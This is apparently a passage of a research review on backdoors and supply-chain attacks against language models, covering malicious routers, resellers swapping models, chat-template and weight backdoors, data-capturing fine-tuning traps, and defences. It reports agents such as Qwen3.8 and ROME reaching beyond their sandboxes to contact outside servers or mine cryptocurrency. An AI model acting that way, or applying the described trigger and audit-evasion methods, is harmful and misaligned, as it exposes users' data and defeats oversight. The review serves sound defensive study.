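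*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers. Nine of them inserted malicious code into tool calls, the commands that an agent then runs on the customer's computer. Seventeen accessed Amazon cloud credentials planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key had passed through it. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one router began altering commands only after 50 requests, and another targeted sessions in which commands ran without a person's approval. These conditions work like a backdoor's trigger, but they are in the router's software, and a short test would probably have missed both attacks.

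Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, found no confirmed malicious insertion in 3,332 answers from relays that accept ordinary card or PayPal payments. The team sent only harmless, self-contained requests, which might not have set off an attack aimed at agents or credentials. Four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Either hidden instructions or inflated accounting would produce this surplus, and a customer can't tell which did. A customer also can't tell from the answers whether a relay stores conversations.

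### Services that supply a different model

An operator can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested eight advertised models from each of three resellers, using a fingerprinting method that compares answers to set questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On test services where the team knew which model was running, the method wrongly flagged 3% of cases without a substitution and missed 5% of substitutions.

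In four of the 11 mismatches, the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so these don't look like attempts to save money. Some of the largest drops in quality came from services that passed the fingerprint test. Gemini-2.5-flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through each of them, compared with 84% through the official service. The study couldn't establish why.

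Wu and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 20 relays. They chose questions that the official models answered reliably and cheaper models often got wrong. Their method flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The worst relay's "Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service. Repeat tests 11 to 18 days later flagged six relays again, but other results changed. Added instructions or different settings can also lower accuracy, so a flag doesn't prove that a relay used another model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also reports silent substitutions among ten commercial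 services, along with lost conversation history and charges that differed from published prices.

A dishonest operator can make substitution harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an operator that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the real model. Asking a model for its name is unreliable, because the operator can secretly instruct it to give a different name. An operator can also serve a quantised version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of quantised and original models, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. The test in *KBF* (2026), which compares factual answers, didn't reject quantised versions either.

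An operator can also make substitution harder to detect by replacing only some of the answers. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the test flagged only 4% of cases in which the cheaper GPT-6 Luna gave a quarter of Astra's answers, and 78% when Luna gave half. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a more sensitive test for open-weight models. The auditor runs their own copy of the advertised model, measures how improbable each answer is under that model, and allows for legitimate differences in settings. With 200 requests per audit and 10% of answers replaced, the test detected the substitution in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 experimental setups. For each honest service, at most 6.9% of audits raised a false alarm. In one setup, however, the test never detected the substitution when the replacement answers came from the previous release of the same model.

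Such audits can be cheap. In *Forty Questions* (2026), it cost $7.20 to ask 104 services 96 questions four times each. But an unusual result still needs an explanation, because, as *DiFR* (2025) points out, honest services can also differ from a reference copy, for example by formatting prompts differently.

### Instructions hidden in the chat template

A customer who downloads a model and runs it privately doesn't have to trust an operator, but the download contains more than weights. A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, and a small program called the chat template turns a conversation into that sequence. GGUF, a popular format for models that people run on their own computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

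Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, planted backdoors by adding fewer than ten lines to this program. Let $T(m)$ be the prompt that the honest template makes from a conversation $m$. The altered template looks for a trigger phrase $\tau$ in the user's latest message and, if it finds it, puts a hidden instruction $\pi$ at the start of the prompt:

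$$T'(m)=\begin{cases}\pi\ \text{followed by}\ T(m) & \text{if the message contains }\tau\\ T(m) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model treats $\pi$ as an instruction from whoever deployed it. Without the trigger, the prompt is identical to an honest provider's, so the backdoor causes no false positives, which is rare for backdoors planted by training. Fine-tuning wouldn't remove the instruction, because it is stored outside the weights.

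The attack worked on 18 models with up to 72 billion parameters. With the trigger "please answer precisely" and an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In one set of tests with agents, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered cases. A third model did so in only 19%, partly because it often ran out of tokens while reasoning. In a demonstration with a shopping agent, the trigger was the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on ordinary checkout pages. In all four runs, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual.

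*BadTemplate* (2026) uses a simpler template that adds the same instruction to every prompt and relies on the model to recognise the trigger. The added instruction may slightly change the model's behaviour even when the trigger is absent.

Anyone can read the template, so neither attack is hidden in the cryptographic sense. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing the template line by line with the original publisher's version. Their poisoned files still passed every security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, because the scans check for malicious software rather than instructions to a model. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models, did not immediately commit to fixing the problem after the team reported it.

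Comparing a model's template with the original works best against someone who repackages another publisher's model. Many honest organisations also customise their templates, so a scanner that flagged every change would raise too many false alarms. An attacker can disguise the trigger to evade a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns. If the original publisher is dishonest, the customer has no honest version to compare with and has to read the template carefully or write a new one.

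### Weights that record the customer's data

A publisher may want the private data that a customer later uses to fine-tune the model. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered weights so that fine-tuning would write some of those data into the model. Their simplest "data trap" is an artificial neuron with input $x$, weights $w$ and bias $b$:

$$h=\max(0,\ \langle w,x\rangle+b).$$

The attacker sets $w$ and $b$ so that few training examples make $h$ positive. When one does, a training step changes the weights and bias by

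$$\Delta w=-\eta g\,x,\qquad \Delta b=-\eta g,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ measures how strongly the error depends on $h$. Dividing $\Delta w$ by $\Delta b$ gives back the example $x$. An attacker who kept the original weights and later obtains the fine-tuned ones can do this calculation.

Suppose the private example is $x=(0.2,\,0.9,\,0.4)$ and $\eta g=5$. The three weights change by −1, −4.5 and −2, and the bias changes by −5. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change recovers the example. If all inputs are zero or positive, the same step also lowers the sum inside the neuron by at least 5 for every later input. With suitable starting values, the neuron then always outputs zero, so further training does not overwrite the stored example.

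The trap closes only if $g$ is positive and large, which usually requires the model to misclassify the captured example. The attacker can make this happen with probability about $1-1/C$ for a task with $C$ classes. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of examples from image and text classifiers. Their attack assumes that the customer fine-tunes all the weights, and the attacker needs access to the fine-tuned weights to recover examples from such models. An attacker who can only query the model could still tell whether a particular record was in the training data, but could reconstruct whole examples only from simple models. The attack needs no harmful output, so a customer who tests the model's behaviour may find nothing wrong.

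In later work, the attacker no longer needs to see the fine-tuned weights. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to repeat their training queries when given a special instruction. After a customer fine-tuned such a model, the same instruction made it repeat the customer's queries. The attacker recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word, and up to 94.9% when the queries' opening words were known. Unlike a data trap, this is a backdoor in the usual sense, with the instruction as its trigger.

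The backdoor is hard to find by guessing because it responds to a nonsense instruction, "abc ijk xyz" followed by a query's first word. This instruction recovered 35.9% of the queries from a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas a request in plain English recovered 6.2%, little more than the 4.6% from an untampered model. A customer who monitors usage might notice the attack, since the main tests drew 2,000 answers for each of at least 50 opening words, or at least 100,000 requests. The attack also depends on the customer training the model to predict the queries as well as the answers. Several popular fine-tuning tools do this by default, but training only on the answers would presumably leave much less to recover.

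Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect training, usually by adding noise. It can reduce both kinds of leak, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that it often makes the model much less useful. Feng and Tramèr showed that with tampered weights, the leak can come close to the maximum the privacy guarantee allows, so customers can't rely on a loose guarantee to protect them better in practice than it promises. Random secrets such as passwords are harder to capture through weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) instead describes an attack through the program code supplied with a model. This code can search the training data directly while fine-tuning runs.

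### Checks on how a model is run

The table compares four checks on how a model is run. Each protects against some of what the operator can do, but none protects against a backdoor already in the weights.

| Check | Keeping prompts | Swapping the model | Adding instructions or changing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with a trusted copy's | No help | Often detects it | Sometimes detects it |
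| Auditing samples of the computation | No help | Detects it in the parts checked | Detects it if the audit covers the whole prompt and the delivered answer |
| Running the service in attested hardware | Prevents it if all the software that handles prompts is covered | Prevents it | Prevents it if all that software is covered |
| Running the model oneself | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it, apart from instructions in the template or supplied code |

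Attested hardware is a processor with a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor signs a statement identifying the software loaded there, which a customer can check before sending a prompt. The statement covers only what the hardware measured. If it identifies the weights but not the program that builds the prompts, the operator can still add instructions. The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way to break the protection.

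Large models may not fit in the protected area. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs fine-tuning and inference on ordinary hardware and checks samples afterwards. The provider divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few layers and, for fine-tuning, a few training steps. It stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer hashes of them, which are short codes that would reveal any later change. The customer then picks blocks for a protected processor to recompute, without ever seeing the weights.

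Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating. If the provider tampered with 1% of the blocks, 300 checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time:

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95.$$

However, a provider that altered only one block out of 8,000 would have less than a 4% chance of being caught. Auditing one answer also doesn't show whether the provider altered the answers the customer didn't check.

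A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or requiring trust in special hardware. According to Jin and colleagues, such proofs can add up to 15 minutes to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to produce a single token. If the model's provider signed its answers, customers could detect changes made by a relay, but the signature wouldn't protect them from the provider itself.

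Customers who run the model themselves don't need these proofs, but they do need suitable hardware and a model whose weights are available. They still have to check the template and any supplied code. If they fine-tune the model and let outsiders query it, it may also leak their training data.

A provider can prove that it ran the promised model even if it trained that model dishonestly. Jin and colleagues assume that the provider publishes a hash of the base model, which serves as the trusted starting point. A provider that planted a backdoor before publishing the hash would pass every later audit. Ruling that out would require verifying the original training as well, including its random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues proposed.

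### When a hidden backdoor is worth the trouble

A company that handles every request to its model usually has little need for a backdoor in the weights. Its server software can target customers more precisely, and it can change that software at any time. The company might still prefer a backdoor if it feared that an employee or investigator would find the targeting code, since code is much easier to understand than billions of weights.

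A hidden backdoor is most useful to a dishonest provider when the provider no longer controls how the model is run. The publisher of an open-weight model can't see a customer's requests or change the answers, so any attack has to be in the files the customer downloads. Customers can read a template, but they may not be able to recognise a backdoor in the weights. A company whose service runs entirely in attested hardware also can't interfere with individual requests. Better checks on how models are run would therefore give a dishonest provider more reason to hide its attack in the weights.

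## What demonstrations and incidents show about the threat

An attacker who hides a backdoor in a model's weights can do harm only if somebody uses the model and the payload has a way to take effect. Most researchers test one or two of these steps and assume the rest, so a high attack success rate in a paper doesn't by itself mean a high risk to a customer.

### From a planted backdoor to actual harm

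Suppose the publisher of an open-weight model wants to steal passwords from one particular company. The company has to adopt the model, and the backdoor has to survive any retraining the company does. The trigger has to reach the model. The agent built on the model needs permission to read the passwords and send them out. Finally, nobody must notice in time to stop it. The chance of success is

$$P=p_{\text{adopted}}\times p_{\text{survives}}\times p_{\text{triggered}}\times p_{\text{permitted}}\times p_{\text{unnoticed}},$$

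where each factor is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened. The percentages in the table are made up to show the arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Step | Starting case | Company blocks most of the agent's network access | Company already runs the model unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model adopted | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Backdoor survives | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Trigger reaches the model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
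| Agent has the permissions it needs | 60% | 3% | 60% |
| Nobody notices in time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Attack succeeds | 1.2% | 0.06% | 24% |

Blocking network access makes the attack twenty times less likely to succeed, even though the backdoor is as well hidden as before. An established provider is more dangerous than an unknown publisher with the same skills because its customers have already completed the first two steps, as the last column shows.

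An attacker who will accept any victim has much better odds than one with a specific target. If 1,000 companies each face a 1.2% risk, the attacker can expect about 12 successes.

Multiplying averages can also understate the risk, because companies that are careless about permissions are probably careless about monitoring too. Suppose half of companies have a 100% chance of granting the permissions and a 90% chance of not noticing, while the other half have chances of 20% and 10%. The averages are 60% and 50%, as in the starting case, and their product is 30%. But the average chance that a company both grants the permissions and doesn't notice is (90% + 2%)/2, or 46%.

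### A support ticket in biblical English

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an office assistant from start to finish. A company downloads a dishonest provider's model and uses it to build an assistant that summarises emails and support tickets and drafts replies. The attacker submits a harmless-looking ticket containing a few sentences in a particular style, such as that of the Bible or a legal document. The style triggers the backdoor, and the assistant adds an invitation to visit the attacker's website to its output. An employee might forward this output to a customer, or the company might save it as a template for future replies.

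This attack avoids two common difficulties. Anyone can write to a support desk, so the attacker can easily deliver the trigger. The payload also needs no special permissions, because writing replies is the assistant's job.

Wei and colleagues tested the biblical style on tasks the attacker hadn't known about when planting the backdoor. In every model they tested this way, the attack success rate was at least 97.0% and the false positive rate was at most 2.5%. These rates measure what the model writes once the ticket arrives, not whether a company would adopt the model or an employee would spot the link. Even a 2.5% false positive rate could give the attack away, because a desk that handles 1,000 ordinary tickets a day would produce 25 unexplained links, and somebody would probably ask where they came from.

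In another version, the attacker hides an instruction in the model's configuration and leaves the weights unchanged. The attack worked on 90.0% of triggered inputs with GPT-4. Wei and colleagues assume that the company can't see the instruction, which is realistic for a hosted service. But a company that downloads a model can read its files, just as it could read the altered chat templates described earlier.

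### Editing a finished model for less than $30

In 2022, Hong and colleagues planted backdoors in finished image classifiers by hand, without training them, which took considerable expertise. In November 2026, two teams reported planting backdoors in finished models, also without training them. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 examined each model's weights, edited some of them and designed a matching trigger.

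The targets were five open-weight models that take both images and text, with between 500 million and 4 billion parameters. Three check images for harmful content, and the other two read text in images. The trigger was a pattern too faint to see that changed each pixel's value by at most four levels. It made the content checkers rate as safe 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. The attack success rate for the text readers was between 78% and 100%. The models performed about as well as before on images without the trigger. In one case, the agent changed only about three weights in every million.

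Each attack cost less than $30 in fees for the agent. That excludes the graphics processor on which the agent tested its edits and the work of getting anyone to use the model. Dabholkar and colleagues assume that the attacker downloads a clean model, edits it and republishes it, perhaps under a name easily mistaken for the original, or that an intruder alters a model a company already uses. A safety filter stopped one of the six runs on content checkers. Even without tampering, the content checkers scored only about 0.5 to 0.8 on the benchmarks, so an attacker might sometimes get a harmful image past them without a backdoor.

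Microsoft's backdoor technique, Lazarus, targets AI agents that can run commands. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons was enough to plant the backdoor. In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run the attacker's code during a routine task. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights. A compromised account or storage system could provide that access, so companies that train their own models are exposed too. Microsoft has not seen any attackers use the technique.

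Defenders can also use AI agents to look for such edits. In tests by Dabholkar and colleagues, an agent that inspected the weights flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones, though the tests covered only a few small models. Microsoft's researchers also found that agents can spot the changes, but say reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals. Normal fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, whereas implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few places. Microsoft recommends comparing every new version with the model it was supposedly built from.

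As with chat templates, the comparison doesn't help if the original publisher planted the backdoor. The two demonstrations add most to the threat from weaker attackers. A dishonest provider could already do all this, but an intruder or a stranger with a free account on a model-sharing site may now be able to do it cheaply and with little expertise.

Microsoft has also studied attacks on post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a language model into a useful agent, often with material from elsewhere. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. Three of these researchers also worked on Microsoft's backdoor scanner. Boisvert and colleagues had already tested the same two routes on customer-service and web-browsing agents. A developer who starts from a trustworthy base model can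 still end up with a backdoored agent after training it on someone else's data.

### Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026, a widely used model behaved in a way that looked like a real attack. The Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage location in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

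*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes an incident that Cohere reported. Asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to a server run by Alibaba's cloud business, but the sandbox blocked the connection. Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

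To investigate, Cohere gave the model the start of its own command and let it write the rest, hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model tried to reach the internal address where cloud servers get their temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions naming a host on the company's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file service. Because Cohere started each command, these figures don't measure how often the model would start one itself.

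Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how it could be left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model in sandboxes where it saved files to Alibaba's own cloud storage, the model might occasionally do the same in later use.

Cornelißen also lists the critics' objections. Cohere published only one record of the behaviour, which ends before the result of the upload command, and it didn't run other companies' models in the same environment. VentureBeat later found that the storage location didn't exist, although it might have existed during the test. Cohere also sells its own models to governments, and in the same post it called for rules on where models come from. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, reports that developers raised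 this conflict of interest within hours. Alibaba had not commented by the following day.

Later tests by other groups provide some of the missing comparisons. Several Qwen3.8 models sometimes contacted Alibaba addresses that nobody had mentioned, while older Qwen models did not. Something in the newer models' training probably caused this, but it could have been accidental or deliberate.

### What 64 replays can show

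In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point tested whether the model had a fixed destination. It replayed the recorded command 64 times, starting just before the address. The model named 52 different hosts, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). Some were invalid or seemed to be on the local machine.

A thief needs stolen data to reach a server they control. If something in the recorded text had triggered a backdoor with one built-in address, most replays should have produced that address. The results therefore count against this simplest kind of backdoor. Cohere's second run of the original prompt, which produced a correct rule, also counts against it. If the prompt had contained the trigger for a backdoor with a 90% attack success rate, a correct rule would have had only a 10% chance of appearing.

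Check Point also found that swapping the names of two transfer tools in an earlier command changed how often the model then contacted the network. This suggests that incidental details of the text influenced what it did next.

The replays can't show how often the model starts an upload that nobody asked for, because each one began after the upload had started. They also can't rule out a backdoor whose destination varies or whose trigger wasn't in the recorded text. Wes concludes that the evidence supports an unsafe attempt but not a proven backdoor, and advises companies not to give the model broad freedom to act until somebody has investigated further. This seems right, since the model isn't safe to leave unsupervised with network access whether or not it has a backdoor.

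Other agents have taken similar actions without any sign of a planted trigger. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) describes ROME, an agent from an Alibaba-backed team, which opened a connection out of its sandbox and tried to mine cryptocurrency during training. In a security test, Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic attributed this and related incidents to recklessness and to the models' tendency to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. An unrequested upload is therefore worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of a planted backdoor.

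### DeepSeek and politically sensitive prompts

In an earlier case, the condition in the prompt looked more like a trigger. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese start-up. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 different additions to the prompt and ran each combination five times, which makes 30,250 tests.

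Without any trigger words, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said that the code was for industrial controls in Tibet, the rate was 27.2% (The Hacker News, 2025), which is 8.2 percentage points higher. CrowdStrike's statement that the risk rose "by up to 50%" refers to a relative increase.

This would be a poor backdoor, with an attack success rate of 27.2% and a false positive rate of 19%. The trigger would add only about eight flawed programs per hundred. The size of the effect is uncertain. Each addition to the prompt was tested 250 times, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, and chance alone could easily move that share by three percentage points. The largest of many such results is also usually partly due to luck. But CrowdStrike also found less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

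Commentators disagreed about what the pattern meant. VentureBeat described an "ideological kill switch embedded deep in the model's weights", because the model often worked out a complete answer to a politically sensitive request in its reasoning and then refused the request. In a security newsletter, Uren (2025) discussed the findings under a headline about DeepSeek and the American model Grok both toeing the party line, which suggests political conformity rather than sabotage.

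The refusals probably reflect deliberate training, but a customer can see them. Insecure code would be a more useful payload because it is harder to notice, yet nothing in these results shows that anyone intended it. Training a model to avoid certain subjects could also make its code worse when those subjects come up. To tell whether the insecure code was deliberate or a side effect, an investigator would need evidence about the training, such as the data or the instructions given to the people who prepared it.

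### No confirmed case so far

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a major provider's model. This is weak evidence that there are none, because a competent attacker's backdoor would probably not have been found.

A made-up example shows how weak. Suppose there was a 5% chance that a particular model contained a backdoor before anyone looked, and that public testing had a 10% chance of finding one if it existed. After the tests find nothing, the chance is

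$$\frac{0.05\times 0.9}{0.05\times 0.9+0.95}\approx 4.5\%.$$

If the tests had a 90% chance of finding a backdoor, a clean result would lower an initial 5% probability that the model has one to about 0.5%. For backdoors that respond only to one customer's name or a secret string, even a 10% chance of detection may be optimistic.

The lack of confirmed cases also doesn't show that providers hide their backdoors well. Major providers may have planted none, because they have a lot to lose from exposure and there are easier ways to attack. The routers that inserted malicious code into agents' commands, for instance, didn't change any model weights. Publicly known cases also exclude any that a company or government has found and kept secret.

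### Limiting what an agent can do

A customer who can't find a backdoor can still make it less useful to an attacker. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in a sandbox, restricting outgoing network traffic, and having a person approve high-impact actions. None of these measures requires the customer to know the trigger, or even whether a backdoor exists. They also help protect against reckless actions by a model that nobody has tampered with.

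Cohere calculates that a service handling ten million agent turns a week could have up to 100 calls of the kind found in the Qwen case. They would all fail if the service allowed connections only to approved addresses and the Beijing server wasn't one of them. Cornelißen recommends blocking outgoing traffic by default, and separately blocking the address that supplies cloud access keys. He also advises logging blocked calls, since that was how Cohere noticed the attempt. Monitoring the model's written reasoning would not have been enough, because the model had written that it wouldn't use tools.

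Wes suggests that companies take an agent whose task doesn't need the internet, check what it can reach, remove that access and confirm that the task still works. But most agents need some access. A coding agent allowed to publish to the company's public code repository, for example, could leak a password through that approved connection. Having a person approve each command helps only if they read it carefully, which becomes less likely as requests increase.

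These limits don't stop a payload that consists of the model's ordinary output. The content checker in *TrojanMaxxing* does harm by classifying a harmful image as safe, and the office assistant by adding a link to a reply. A more serious example comes from *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), in which a model trained on poisoned data reliably wrote an attacker's cryptographic key, up to 100 characters long, into its code when the trigger was present. If a programmer used that code, the attacker would already know the key protecting the data. A sandbox around the agent wouldn't prevent this, because the harm would begin after the code left the sandbox.

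The paper recommends treating everything a language model writes as untrusted and assessing code carefully before running it. A reviewer could defeat the cryptographic key attack by requiring programs to generate their own keys, even if no one suspected the model. It is harder to find a similar rule for an image checker, which is used so that people don't have to look at the images. A company could have people review a random sample, but they would probably miss the images from an attacker who sends only a few.

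## How the assumed attacker decides which results matter

Before researchers test an attack, they make assumptions about what the attacker can see and change. A customer who faces a different attacker may learn little from the result, even if the experiment was careful. Few researchers have compared these assumptions with how organisations build and use models.

### What 271 practitioners reported

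In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues used a survey to make this comparison. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked on AI systems answered some or all of its 43 questions. Among other things, they reported whether outsiders could reach their training data, weights, inputs and outputs, how much of their data came from public sources, and whether they built on other people's models.

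Grosse and colleagues compared the survey answers with the access that six kinds of published attack require. The six were backdoors, poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy, altered inputs that fool an untampered model, copying a model by querying it, and two ways of extracting information about the training data. Each kind of attack was possible against some of the respondents' systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had more access than is realistic.

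Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. At most 10.7% of survey respondents took that share of their data from public sources, and a single attacker would control only part of that public data. In eight of 11 papers on fooling a model through repeated queries, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Respondents more commonly allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

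Only 4.7% of respondents said outsiders could reach both the training data and the model's inputs, which an outsider needs to plant a backdoor directly and then trigger it. This figure leaves out organisations at risk from backdoors in other ways, through data altered at a public source or models that already contained a backdoor when they arrived. Almost half of respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties. By this count, about ten times as many were exposed to a dishonest publisher as to an outsider with direct access, yet only 12 of the 32 papers studied a victim who fine-tunes someone else's model.

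The survey is less informative about language models because the team didn't send the questionnaire to people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, and the backdoor papers in the comparison were mostly about images. The answers are also self-reported, and practitioners may not know every way an attacker could get into their systems.

### More models from outside

Figures from finance suggest that firms now depend more on outside suppliers for AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17% two years earlier, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood it.

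In the wider economy, 45.75% of Spanish firms that use AI buy ready-made commercial products, 32.81% pay outside companies to develop or modify systems, and 21.66% have their own staff modify open-source ones, according to Spain's statistics office, INE. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that financial firms in Britain have asked regulators to scrutinize third-party models and data more closely.

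These surveys suggest that the dishonest provider is a relevant threat model for more firms than it was in 2023. A firm that trains no models has no training data for an outsider to poison, but the models it gets from a supplier may contain backdoors that the supplier planted or failed to notice. However, none of the surveys repeats the questions Grosse and colleagues asked, and a "third-party" product could be anything from downloaded weights to a hosted chatbot.

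### How researchers choose an attacker

Papers on poisoning language models usually assume an outsider who can change part of the data. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort these papers by the access they assume and object that few explain how the attacker gets it. Developers filter the text they collect from the web, and they usually produce their fine-tuning data under their own supervision and keep it private.

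He and colleagues want researchers to show that poisoned data can get into a real dataset. They cite earlier work on Wikipedia, where an attacker can time edits to land just before one of the periodic snapshots that developers train on. Graf and colleagues later provided this kind of evidence by estimating how many web comments reach the training data.

Another solution is to assume an attacker who already has the access. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) consider employees and misaligned AI models the most capable attackers because they can directly reach a developer's datasets and the system that scores a model's answers. In one of their attacks, that scoring system gives poisoned rewards during reinforcement learning.

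Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MEASER*, are unusually explicit about the attacker they assume. They study malware hidden in open-weight models. The attacker stores a malicious program in the weights by slightly changing their values, then supplies code that extracts and runs it. Tan and colleagues call this code the trigger, but the attack isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, because it doesn't depend on what anyone types into the model.

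Their threat models combine three choices. The attacker is either the provider or an outsider, hides the malware either during training or when the model is shared, and puts the extraction code either in the model file or in the separate software that runs the model. Of the eight combinations, Tan and colleagues keep the one in which the provider adds both parts when sharing the model. They reject the others for these reasons:

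- Outsiders can't reach the training process, which excludes two combinations.
- Providers have no reason to tamper with separate software when they can put the code in the model file, which excludes two more.
- A provider who embedded malware during training would disrupt the training and waste computing power.
- Outsiders who attack at a later stage must find a weakness in the sharing site or the software, which takes effort and may stop working after an update. This excludes the last two.

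The choice is sensible for a study of what providers can do, but it doesn't show that the other attacks are rare. The paper's introduction mentions a weakness in a popular package for running models that affected more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face. An outsider could have exploited it, although Tan and colleagues excluded that kind of attack because they considered it too resource-intensive.

The choice of attacker also determined what Tan and colleagues had to test. A provider doesn't need to break in anywhere, so the main obstacle is what customers do to the model after downloading it. In experiments on four language models, Tan and colleagues recovered the malware without a single wrong bit after quantising the weights or fine-tuning them with adapters. If they had assumed an outside attacker, they would first have had to establish whether that attacker could get the malware into the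 file.

### What changes when the builder is the attacker

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) assume that the model's builder carries out attacks that earlier papers had attributed to outsiders. The builder wants to influence public opinion, for instance by making the model speak badly of a politician whenever a user asks about them. Earlier studies had mostly kept the poisoned share of the data at 5% or less so that the developer wouldn't notice. A dishonest builder doesn't need to hide the poisoning during training, so Das and colleagues also tested 33%, 50% and 100%.

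The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open-weight model, and had another language model rate the negativity of its answers from 0 to 1. The untampered model scored 0.13. The table compares two of the five methods. In virtual prompt injection, an existing attack, GPT-4 writes the biased answers for the poisoned data, while in plain fine-tuning Llama writes them itself.

| Topic | GPT-4's answers, 5% poisoned | GPT-4's answers, 100% poisoned | Llama's answers, 5% poisoned | Llama's answers, 100% poisoned |
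|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Joe Biden | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

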